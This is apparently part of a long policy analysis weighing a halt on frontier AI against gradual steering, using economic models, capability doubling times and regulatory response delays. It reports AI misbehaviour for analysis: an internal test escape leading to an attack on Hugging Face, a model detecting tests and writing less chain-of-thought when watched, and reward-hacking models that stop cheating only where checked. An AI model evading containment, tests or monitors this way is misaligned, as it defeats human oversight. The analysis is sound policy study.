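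Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles propose a compromise in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A regulator first decides whether a developer may release a system at once or must try it in a sandbox, a restricted trial that limits the harm it can do. The regulator then uses the results to allow a public release or order a withdrawal. In their model, taxing developers for expected harm works less well, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot see what each of them believes. But the scheme needs a sandbox that contains the system, and OpenAI's test environment failed to contain one in July 2026.

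These models mostly concern the release and use of AI, but a halt on frontier development would apply earlier, when a company decides whether to train a more capable system.

### An adaptive speed limit

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by doing with learning by waiting. A company learns by doing as it raises the technology level, which can stand for either development or deployment. It learns by waiting as time passes at a fixed level. Some side effects become visible only after enough time, however much anyone uses the technology. Learning by doing is risky because nobody can lower the level again, while learning by waiting delays the benefits.

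In the model, the technology is either good or bad, and nobody knows which. A higher level of the technology increases the gains if it is good and the harms if it is bad. The company is keener to expand than society is, because it does not suffer all the harm or because it captures an outsized share of the gains. It may also know things that the regulator does not.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit. In each period the regulator sets a maximum level based on what she has learned so far, and the company may choose any level up to that cap without paying anything. If the level were training compute, for instance, the regulator might set a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP this year. She could raise it next year if the evidence was reassuring and leave it unchanged if the evidence was alarming. The rule is therefore a form of pacing that can turn into a halt.

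Their first theorem is that, within the model, this rule gives society the best possible worst-case guarantee, whatever the company privately learns and however much its interests differ from society's. The regulator sets the cap at the path she would choose if she ran the company herself with only her own information. In the worst case, the company knows no more than she does and follows the cap exactly, so society gets the result she would have chosen. If the company goes more slowly, it must have a reason, such as bad news or the hope of learning more before it commits itself. Because the company is keener to expand than society is, a reason strong enough to hold it back would be strong enough for society too. On average, society therefore does at least as well as it would have on the regulator's own path.

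The second theorem concerns whether the regulator would keep to the rule. She might announce one policy and later find a better one, and a company that expected this could change its behaviour to influence her. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive cap is the only rule that offers the full guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it. Other rules can offer the same guarantee at the start, for example by adding payments that vary below the cap, but at some point she could change those payments in a way that is never worse for society and sometimes better. This matters for AI because governments can rarely bind their successors. The adaptive cap doesn't need a binding promise because keeping it remains in the regulator's interest, although she could still give in to lobbying or political pressure.

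An extension of the model allows for safety work, in which researchers or lawmakers may turn a bad technology into a good one over time. This work gets no easier, and may get harder, as the level rises. A slower pace then allows time to reduce the danger as well as to learn about it.

The guarantee has gaps that matter for an international halt. It covers the company's private knowledge and motives, but it does not protect society from a regulator who badly misjudges the chance that the technology is dangerous. The model includes only one company, so it leaves out rivals who could race ahead in other countries. It also sets an infinite penalty for breaking the cap, which amounts to assuming that enforcement never fails. In the worked example, that assumption would remove half of the problem included in s.

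Two other assumptions could make the cap too strict. Deployment is often less permanent than assumed, because a company can withdraw a product or delete a model, although nobody can delete published weights or research that rivals have already learned from. Some companies might also be more cautious than society would like, for instance if courts made them pay for every harm while customers kept most of the benefits, and a cap cannot make those companies move faster.

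Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where the cap should be, who should set it or how anyone would enforce it. Writing in June 2026, they judged the 2023 call for a pause premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal. The Hugging Face attack came the following month. Most of its damage was repairable, so it does not overturn their judgement about 2023, but it weakens the reassurance they drew from the earlier record.

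### Objections to the argument

Waiting also causes permanent losses. A patient who dies before AI produces a cure cannot benefit from it. Sunstein accepts this kind of point, noting that a country that delays drilling for oil by five years can never have that oil at the time it otherwise would have. Precautions can also create new dangers, as when a country builds nuclear power stations to reduce its use of coal. He therefore writes of "irreversibilities, not irreversibility", and the OECD warns that the costs of a policy can be as irreversible as the harms it prevents.

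Even an unused power to stop could do harm. Gans (2024) cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of legal liability. If investors expected a halt, they might similarly cut back on useful AI research long before any government ordered one.

These losses belong in c, the cost of waiting, and they can be large without changing the answer. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the general rule that a company should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information that waiting would bring. In the worked example, waiting with a perfect stop is worthwhile until c reaches about 5.3, more than half the benefit of a safe technology. With s at 0.5, the limit falls to about 2.6. A society that delays AI loses what it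 would have gained in those years, but unlike one that goes extinct, it can still build AI and benefit from it later.

That reply works only if the delay ends. Suppose regulators catch half of all real dangers but stop some safe technologies by mistake, and never lift the order. In the example, waiting becomes worse than going ahead once they stop more than about 18% of safe technologies. Advocates of a halt therefore need a reliable way to end one, and cannot treat false alarms as harmless.

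Some opponents of a pause object that every large change is irreversible to some degree, so a rule of delaying irreversible changes would have meant holding back the industrial revolution in the eighteenth century. Since industrialisation made most people much better off, these opponents conclude that the rule is a bad one.

The objection refutes the claim that people should delay any change they cannot undo. Sunstein rejects that claim too, because anyone can make an action sound irreversible by describing it narrowly enough. For example, a couple who spend July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else. His principle applies only to harms that are both serious and permanent, and Fisher's version also requires that people be able to learn something useful by waiting. Eighteenth-century governments could predict little of what factories would do to the world, and no institution could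 have stopped factories everywhere. With s close to zero, the calculation in the worked example would have favoured going ahead.

A good outcome does not prove that a gamble was wise. If a technology has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, people who go ahead will be fine 19 times out of 20 and will probably believe that they chose well. Industrialisation gives mixed support to the policy of going ahead and correcting harms later. Legislatures could restrict child labour and coal smoke after the harm became obvious, but some of the greenhouse gases from burning fossil fuels stay in the atmosphere for centuries.

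A more damaging objection is that waiting might teach people nothing. Fisher wrote in 1997 that the option to postpone has value only because the decision maker expects to learn by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", in which information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. That is reasonable for a forest, since people can find out how much they value it while it stands. It is less obviously reasonable for AI, because researchers may be unable to learn how a superintelligence would behave without building one.

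During a halt on new models, researchers could still study today's models, and what they learned about why training produces unintended goals might apply to stronger systems. They could also use the time to improve defences, even if they learned nothing new about how likely the danger was. But neither benefit is certain. Learning by doing has a worse problem with the gravest harms, because nobody would survive an extinction to learn from it. It can help prevent such harms only if weaker systems give a clear enough warning first.

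If neither waiting nor weaker systems could reveal anything or make the technology safer, option value would no longer support a halt. Society would then have to choose between going ahead and never building the technology. In the worked example, never building it is worth zero, so it is better than going ahead only if the chance of danger is above about 9%.

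## The case that gradual progress can be steered

The argument for waiting is much less convincing if weaker AI systems fail first, in ways that people can see and fix, because society could then keep building AI and still learn in time to avoid irreversible harm. Two essays from 2025 give the best-known versions of this view. Both argue that people can adapt as AI improves, but one predicts superintelligence soon and the other questions whether the idea makes sense.

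### Altman's smooth curve

In June 2025 Sam Altman published *The Gentle Singularity*. A singularity usually means a point when AI improves so fast that nobody can predict what follows. Altman thought this acceleration had already begun and felt surprisingly ordinary. As an example, he said that people were amazed when AI could write a beautiful paragraph, but very soon wondered when it would write a novel.

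He expected AI progress to keep accelerating because its gains compound. AI makes researchers more productive, some of them by two or three times, he had heard, and they use part of that extra productivity to build better AI. He called this a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, since people still run the process. Income from AI also pays for more data centres, and robots may one day build other robots and chip factories.

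Altman expected it to be gentle anyway, because of how people experience exponential growth. If something doubles every year, the coming year always brings as much growth as all the previous years combined. The curve always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, but it is "one smooth curve", and he thought living through it would feel "impressive but manageable". He gives the example of AI in 2025, which would have sounded wild in 2020 even though the five years in between did not feel that way.

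He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he also expects workers to find new things to do, as they did after the industrial revolution, and the world to become rich enough to try policies it could not afford before. He admits that some things "will go really wrong", and that a small flaw in a system with hundreds of millions of users can do a lot of harm. In his plan, researchers first solve alignment, which he defines as reliably getting AI to act on what people collectively want over the long term. Companies then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country controls too much of it.

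Altman relies on society's ability to adapt mainly in the second step, after researchers have solved alignment. Someone who fears a permanent loss of control can agree with nearly everything he says about adaptation, because they worry that researchers won't solve alignment in the first place.

Zvi Mowshowitz criticises Altman's plan in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. He summarises it as solving alignment and then muddling through, and complains that Altman gives no method for the first part. He also sees a conflict between the two steps, since AI that acts on what everyone collectively wants cannot easily give each user wide freedom as well. He answers the claim that people can adapt to almost anything by saying that some harms are like decapitation, and that people cannot adapt to competing with something sufficiently more capable than they are. The calm of 2025 does not reassure him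 either, because a world close to building superintelligence looks normal until somebody builds it.

That last objection is the strongest, because Altman's comparison of 2020 with 2025 covers only years in which people could still outperform AI at most work. Mowshowitz himself replies on Altman's behalf that if people are still alive and in control after the transition, they can settle the remaining questions then, with superintelligent help. This is reasonable for taxes and jobs, but it assumes that people survive and stay in control.

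### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are optimistic for almost the opposite reason. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society, but over decades, and they think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

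They divide the process into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies build products with it, people learn to use the products, and eventually organisations and laws change to fit. Each stage can only go so fast, and a better model does little to speed up the later ones. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) reports that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users tried one on any given day. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite its obvious drawbacks. The gap between what technology can do and how it is used has not closed, though the ChatGPT figures are now old. In November 2026 a columnist in Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* noted that OpenAI was claiming solutions to 377 open mathematical questions while the columnist's bank still had no chatbot that could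 sort out a funds transfer.

Narayanan and Kapoor also separate what an AI system can do from the power it has. Many of the limits on its power lie outside it, such as the time a drug trial takes, and it cannot remove them by improving its own design. So they do not think recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence. They think that people can use outside limits to control AI even if its goals are wrong, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

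In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's account of jobs, but thought that AI's unpredictable new abilities made it abnormal and could justify extraordinary government powers, including bans on releasing some products. They answered in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that governments should choose resilience over non-proliferation. Non-proliferation means keeping a dangerous capability out of most people's hands. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and was enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium. Narayanan and Kapoor see no such bottleneck for AI, and models with published weights are only months behind the best. To enforce non-proliferation, governments would have to license releases,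 restrict published weights and perhaps limit where researchers can move, and one cheaper training method could still defeat the scheme.

Building resilience means improving society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. For years, automated tools have found software flaws at a scale no human can match. Although anyone can download these tools, they came to be used mainly for defense because defenders have better access to their own systems. In biology, companies can screen orders for synthetic DNA and governments can track dangerous materials. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI.

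This is a strong argument against trying to stop a capability from spreading after someone has created it. It is weaker against a halt that binds every developer, because there would be no newer model to copy or catch up with. The claim that AI has no physical bottleneck also leaves out the concentrated supply of advanced chips, on which most treaty proposals rely. Resilience can help people recover from a disaster only if they survive it.

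Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that slow diffusion gives no protection against misuse, because attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They do not expect the transition to be smooth by default, and they think schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk.

The attack on Hugging Face, which came out of an internal test, also challenges one of their central claims, that benefits and risks arise when someone deploys AI and not when someone develops it. A defender could say that giving agents tools and a possible route to the internet already counts as deployment, and that outside control worked in the end. Brian Jackson, an analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026), points out that the models were pursuing a task people had given them and that OpenAI could still shut them down. But if internal tests count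 as deployment, a policy aimed at deployment has to apply inside the laboratory, well before any product exists.

A second difficulty is that their essay describes what they consider the median outcome and gives no probabilities. The case for being able to halt frontier AI concerns outcomes far worse than the median, and it can hold even if the chance of disaster is only 5%. Their answer is the title of a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They may be right that nobody can estimate the chance of disaster well, but that would also mean nobody can be confident it is close to zero.

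### The steering loop

OpenAI's approach to steering, which it calls iterative deployment, is to release AI in steps so that society can understand each level of capability before the next. The company once hesitated to publish the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of what people would do with them. In *Our principles* (2026), Altman calls that worry misplaced but says it led OpenAI to this strategy. He writes that "society and technology co-evolve, and that requires time".

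In outline, a developer gives a new model to a limited group, watches what happens and fixes the faults. Governments or the industry then turn the lessons into rules, and the developer releases the model more widely. The process repeats with the next model.

The limited release has to be safe enough that a failure does little damage, and the developer must keep the weights private so that it can withdraw the model. But staff use a model before anyone outside does, so a failure during internal use, like the one in July, happens before the loop has begun. In February 2026 Altman suggested that OpenAI had models beyond its public ones and that the technology it was using internally was speeding up its research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*.

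Steering has its best record in observing AI's effects. Few people foresaw that flattering chatbots would feed some users' delusions, and the AI manipulation of elections that many predicted has not happened, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out. Only real use could correct these forecasting errors.

But observers learn little from a system that behaves differently when someone is watching. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez says safety testers found that OpenAI's Astra model could detect about half the time that it was in a test. When told that someone was reading its chain of thought, the written record of its reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers said they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expects reading the chain of thought to become less useful as models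 do more of their computation without writing it out, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

Companies must also report the incidents they see. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds important limitations in the EU requirement. It cites the Australian breach and a May 2026 incident at RubyGems, a library of shared software, as examples of events that could go unreported.

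Repair works when someone can find the cause and distribute a fix before too much harm is done. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage and that 15-year-olds could knock major websites offline, until software and patching improved. Society could learn from those attacks because the websites could be restored, but an engineered virus that spread worldwide in weeks would leave no time for similar trial and error. A repair can also appear to work when it hasn't. A model trained to stop cheating may stop altogether or only where it predicts a check, and a test can't distinguish between the two.

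One company's fix does not bind its rivals, so the loop needs rules. As rule-makers learn, they can loosen rules as well as tighten them. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later reversed course, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that rule-making is a weak step. They blame decades of accumulated veto points in American government, and in May 2026 they had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as audits. Competition also weakens voluntary rules. Rodriguez notes that since 2025 OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

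Before a wider release, the developer has to judge whether a small trial predicts what will happen with hundreds of millions of users, and it loses money if it delays. When Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's safety research, resigned in 2024, he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Altman and Brockman replied that there was "no proven playbook" and that empirical understanding could guide them, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*. Their reply defends learning from experience but doesn't address Leike's complaint about the company's priorities.

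### Three meanings of "gradual"

People use "gradual" for three separate claims about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether progress will be gradual, "allowing people and institutions to adapt", or will come in disruptive jumps. Their wording makes adaptation sound like part of what "gradual" means.

Altman claims that AI progress will follow a smooth curve, with each model only somewhat better than the one before.

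Progress can be smooth but still too fast for people to respond in time, which depends on how quickly they can act as well as how quickly the technology improves. Suppose a country needs two years to pass a law and put it into effect. If some measure of AI capability doubles every year, it will have grown fourfold by then. If it doubles every four months, it will have grown 64-fold, even though the growth is just as smooth.

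The third claim is that there will be warning before disaster, because weaker systems will first cause smaller harms of the same kind and people will understand them. Smooth progress does not guarantee this either. If an attack has 50 independent steps that must all succeed, an AI that steadily improves from 90% to 99% reliability on each step raises its chance of completing the attack from about 1 in 200 to about 3 in 5. Failed attempts would serve as a warning, but an AI that could estimate its own chances might not try until it expected to succeed.

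Dependence on AI could also grow gradually and without clear warning, because no single event would have to mark the point where it becomes irreversible.

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the second claim, applied to AI's effects on society. They say these effects will be slow even if capabilities advance rapidly, so a startling new model does not refute them. Altman asserts the first claim and bases the second on his trust that people will adapt quickly. Neither essay offers much support for the third, which matters most for extinction and loss of control. The incidents of 2026 show that some failures give early warning, but an AI that hid its intentions until it was strong enough to act on them would give none.

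### How the optimists have moved

Altman has attached more conditions to his optimism at some times than at others. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), written two years before his essay *The Gentle Singularity*, warned that given a possible risk to human existence, "we can't just be reactive". It proposed an international inspectorate and suggested that developers might agree to limit annual growth in capability, but the later essay mentioned neither idea.

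In February 2026 he told an interviewer that he now expected a faster takeoff than he originally had, and that he found this stressful. In April, *Our principles* restated the case for iterative deployment but added that it was not OpenAI's only safety strategy. He expected that the company would at times have to work with governments and rival developers to solve serious problems before going further.

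The Hugging Face attack made Altman more willing to slow AI development. In 2023 he had criticised the open letter calling for a pause for missing most of the technical nuance. In July 2026 he said that AI might have to slow down so that society could prepare, according to Inc. Russia. By September he was saying that the trajectory of progress "has steepened", in a post that Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* reports, though he insisted that pacing did not mean stopping. Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’* reports that he also conceded that earlier safety frameworks had mainly covered the deployment of finished models and that the industry needed tools for the development stage. OpenAI now prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are under control, before some of its training runs. This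 adds a check before the limited release, at the point where the loop failed in July.

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold, and at the first threshold they would have to show that they can monitor their models. The thresholds would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would score lower. Perplexity gives companies a common scale but does not directly measure whether a model can hack or deceive.

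Altman and Brockman also write that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. This is a change of mind for Altman, who in 2025 planned to distribute superintelligence widely as soon as researchers had solved alignment. If no developer could pass the first test, the proposal would in effect be a halt until one could, but it would depend on companies agreeing to it and keeping their word.

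Narayanan's position has changed less. Commenting in September 2026 on an Anthropic chart of how much of its research AI does, he predicted that automating even 100% of tasks in most cognitive jobs would bring no sudden change, because people would still do the work that falls between tasks and that nobody can specify precisely. He cited software engineering, where many companies have AI write nearly all their code but ship products only moderately faster. He also called this human bottleneck essential to staying in control, but warned that "full RSI", recursive self-improvement in a closed loop without people, could remove it. He thought such a loop was arguably a better target for regulation than training compute.

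A year earlier, he and Kapoor had written that their approach held even for self-improving AI, and had admitted only in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if developers achieved it. A rule against AI self-improvement would leave most AI development free to continue. But because the rule would govern what companies do before release, a regulator would need to monitor work inside their laboratories to enforce it.

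## How fast capability compounds compared with how fast institutions respond

Steering works only if people respond to a warning before AI has improved enough to turn a small failure into a large one. If some measure of capability doubles every T months, and an effective response takes R months, the measure grows in the meantime by a factor of

2^(R/T).

If a law again takes two years, capability grows 64-fold in that time if it doubles every four months, about 11-fold if it doubles every seven months, and about 295-fold if it doubles every 89 days. Researchers have published all three doubling times, for the same measure, within the last two years. Because the doubling time T is in the exponent, cutting it by a little more than half raises the growth from 11-fold to 295-fold.

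The measure is the length of the tasks that AI can complete, not how dangerous it is. An AI that handles 64-hour tasks is not 64 times as dangerous as one that handles one-hour tasks. It might be no more dangerous, or it might have become able to do something catastrophic.

The formula is still useful, because it gives a condition for steering to work. Let G be the ratio between the level at which AI could do irreversible harm and the level at which it first gives a warning that people understand. A response arrives in time only if 2^(R/T) is smaller than G, or equivalently if

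R < T × log₂G.

If the warning comes when AI is at an eighth of the dangerous level, society has three doublings to act. Nobody knows G, but people have measured T and R.

### Time horizons

The best-known estimates of T come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do self-contained tasks, and records how long their successful attempts take. It then has an AI agent try each task six times, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long the task takes humans. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

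A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who need longer than someone who knows it well.

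To find the 50% point, METR needs tasks that the AI often fails, and it has been running out of them. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its task suite and estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, but warned that the suite still had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Near the suite's upper limit, a few successes or failures can change the estimate a lot.

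On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which published METR's suite of much longer and more open-ended tasks. The growth has not slowed. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing figures from The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length would grow about 100-fold during a 24-month delay.

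The models did much worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models largely on problems with answers that software can check, so a trend measured on such problems may be weak evidence of progress on other tasks.

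In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that the tasks AI agents can handle in real work are far shorter than METR's benchmark suggests. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google have released about agents working inside the companies. The agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusts OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

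A fixed 33-fold gap would delay every milestone by about five doublings, or 20 months at a four-month doubling time, but it wouldn't change how much AI improves during a response delay. Naam's more important claim is that the real-world horizon is also growing far more slowly than forecast, at least at OpenAI between June and October. If the doubling time on real work were 12 months, a 24-month delay would allow only fourfold growth.

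OpenAI's records suggest the doubling time may be shorter. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks by October. The agents did better on these longer tasks than they had on tasks half as long seven months earlier, which implies a doubling time under seven months at those success rates. However, staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, and the success rate varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

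Both readings can be right, because performance at 80% reliability may improve slowly while occasional success on hard tasks improves quickly. Which one matters depends on the use, since a company that wants to replace an engineer needs an agent that almost always succeeds, while a 35% success rate may be enough for a hacker who can try again after each failure.

### The Epoch index and the cyber trend

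A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, does not depend on one set of tasks. According to Epoch AI, it combines at least four benchmark scores per model, drawn from more than three dozen benchmarks. Its scale is arbitrary. Globaia, which charts the data, notes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, and that earlier scores can shift when Epoch refits the index.

The best score rose by about eight points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI. A later estimate puts the rise at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Each model's score is uncertain by a few points (OpenAI's o1, for example, scores 142.7, with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7), so a change of pace lasting only a few months would be hard to see.

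Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, eight points a year is a doubling every 7.5 months, and 14 points a year is a doubling every 4.3 months. This explains most of the disagreement between people who quote seven months, which fits the older trend, and people who quote four, which fits the faster trend since 2024. The index and the horizon are not independent evidence, because both rely on tasks that a computer can score.

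The UK's AI Security Institute tracks cyber ability, which is more directly tied to harm. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete unaided doubles about every eight months, which would mean eightfold growth in two years. The estimate predates Claude Mythos, so it probably understates the present pace.

### Whether AI research speeds itself up

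All these calculations treat T as fixed. If AI systems speed up the research that improves them, T shrinks during the delay. Suppose capability doubles every seven months for a year and then, because research has become twice as fast, every three and a half months for another year. It grows about 35-fold over the two years, compared with 11-fold if the doubling time stays at seven months.

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its research Claude does, but that share is a poor guide to how much faster the research goes. By Amdahl's law, if AI did half of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only twice as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. If the index rose steadily towards 100%, research could therefore speed up very little for years and then a great deal at the end. As of September, Anthropic had found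 no sustained doubling of its research pace.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. In November it found that the company's scores on its own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Allowing for other sources of error, METR thought the true figure could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

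METR's estimate is higher than Anthropic's most recent figure, 1.7, because it includes models that the company had not released. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. This makes steering harder, because outsiders who rely on released products will notice an acceleration late, which adds to R just as T is falling.

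There are good reasons to doubt the figure. METR acknowledges that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute does not settle that point, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. Anthropic's gain has not shown up clearly across the industry, where Epoch's trend line is still straight. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only slightly above Epoch's 14, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских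 задач* (2026).

Outsiders can't properly check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it "hard to say exactly how much". Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher alarmed by the findings, still wants "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

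Even a real doubling of pace would not prove the process can sustain itself. Suppose each doubling of capability makes research g times as fast, but the next doubling needs d times as much research because the easy discoveries have already been made. Each doubling then takes d/g times as long as the one before.

With g = 1.5 and d = 1.2, for example, if the first doubling takes four months, the next takes 3.2 and the one after that 2.6. The formula implies infinitely many doublings within 20 months, so in reality some bottleneck would have to slow progress first. With the two values swapped, the doublings take four months, then five, then more than six, so progress slows even though AI helps at every step. If g and d are equal, the trend stays exponential, which IFP considers possible even with fully automated research.

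METR's estimate of how much AI is helping now bears on g, but d is harder to measure. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck serious enough to stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it is not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

One likely bottleneck is choosing what to research. OpenAI's staff still credit people with most of the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, although one pre-training researcher doubted that the human advantage would last long. METR's failed attempt to get useful evaluations from AI models supports the staff's view. But IFP describes an Anthropic experiment in which models proposed and tested hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. That problem had a score to improve, however,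 and much of research consists of deciding what is worth measuring.

The evidence therefore supports an acceleration at one leading company, probably caused in large part by AI. It doesn't yet show that g exceeds d. Governments have to plan without knowing whether it does, and a law designed for a seven-month doubling time may take effect when the doubling time is much shorter.

### How long responses take

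The European Union's AI Act is a fair test of how quickly a large democracy can regulate AI, because the EU started early and saw the law through. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. The EU's institutions reached a political agreement about 32 months later, in December 2023, and the law entered into force in August 2024. Duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only in August 2026, about 32 months after the agreement and more than five years after the proposal.

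The original proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators wrote most of those rules after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The response took 44 months from that release. Over that period, task length would grow about 80-fold if it doubled every seven months and about 2,000-fold if it doubled every four. The real figure is between the two because the trend sped up partway through.

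Some of this delay was deliberate, because legislators wanted to give companies time to prepare, and they could have shortened the schedule in an emergency. The next response should also be much faster, since the Commission can now demand information, test models, impose fines and require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Those powers apply mainly to models that companies put on the market, so they may not help with a danger that appears inside a laboratory.

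Other responses in 2026 took weeks or months. OpenAI took about eight weeks from its first warning signs to recognise the Hugging Face attack, and Australia waited 83 days to hear of the Medicare breach. Careful outside review was slower. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but concluded that they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. That judgement became public on 5 November, 113 days later. At a four-month doubling time, that delay is nearly one doubling.

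### When steering is fast enough

The table gives the longest delay that still lets a response arrive in time, for three values of G. These values are examples, since nobody has measured how much warning AI will give.

| Growth between the first clear warning and irreversible harm (G) | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 7 months | 4 months | 3 months |
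| 10-fold | 23 months | 13 months | 10 months |
| 100-fold | 47 months | 27 months | 19 months |

Steering looks feasible when the people who must act already have the authority and can use it within about three months. A company or a regulator with powers like the Commission's can withdraw a model that fast. At any of the measured doubling times, they need a warning only about one doubling ahead.

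Steering that depends on new legislation needs far more warning. If capability doubles every seven months, a law that takes two years would be in time if the warning came from systems at about a tenth of the dangerous level or below. If it doubles every four months, the warning would have to come from systems at less than a sixty-fourth of that level. A law that took 44 months, as the EU's did, would be too late in every case in the table except one, where the warning comes from systems at a hundredth of the dangerous level and capability doubles every seven months. Current evidence favours a doubling time close to four months on tasks that software can check, but the doubling time for messier work is much less certain.

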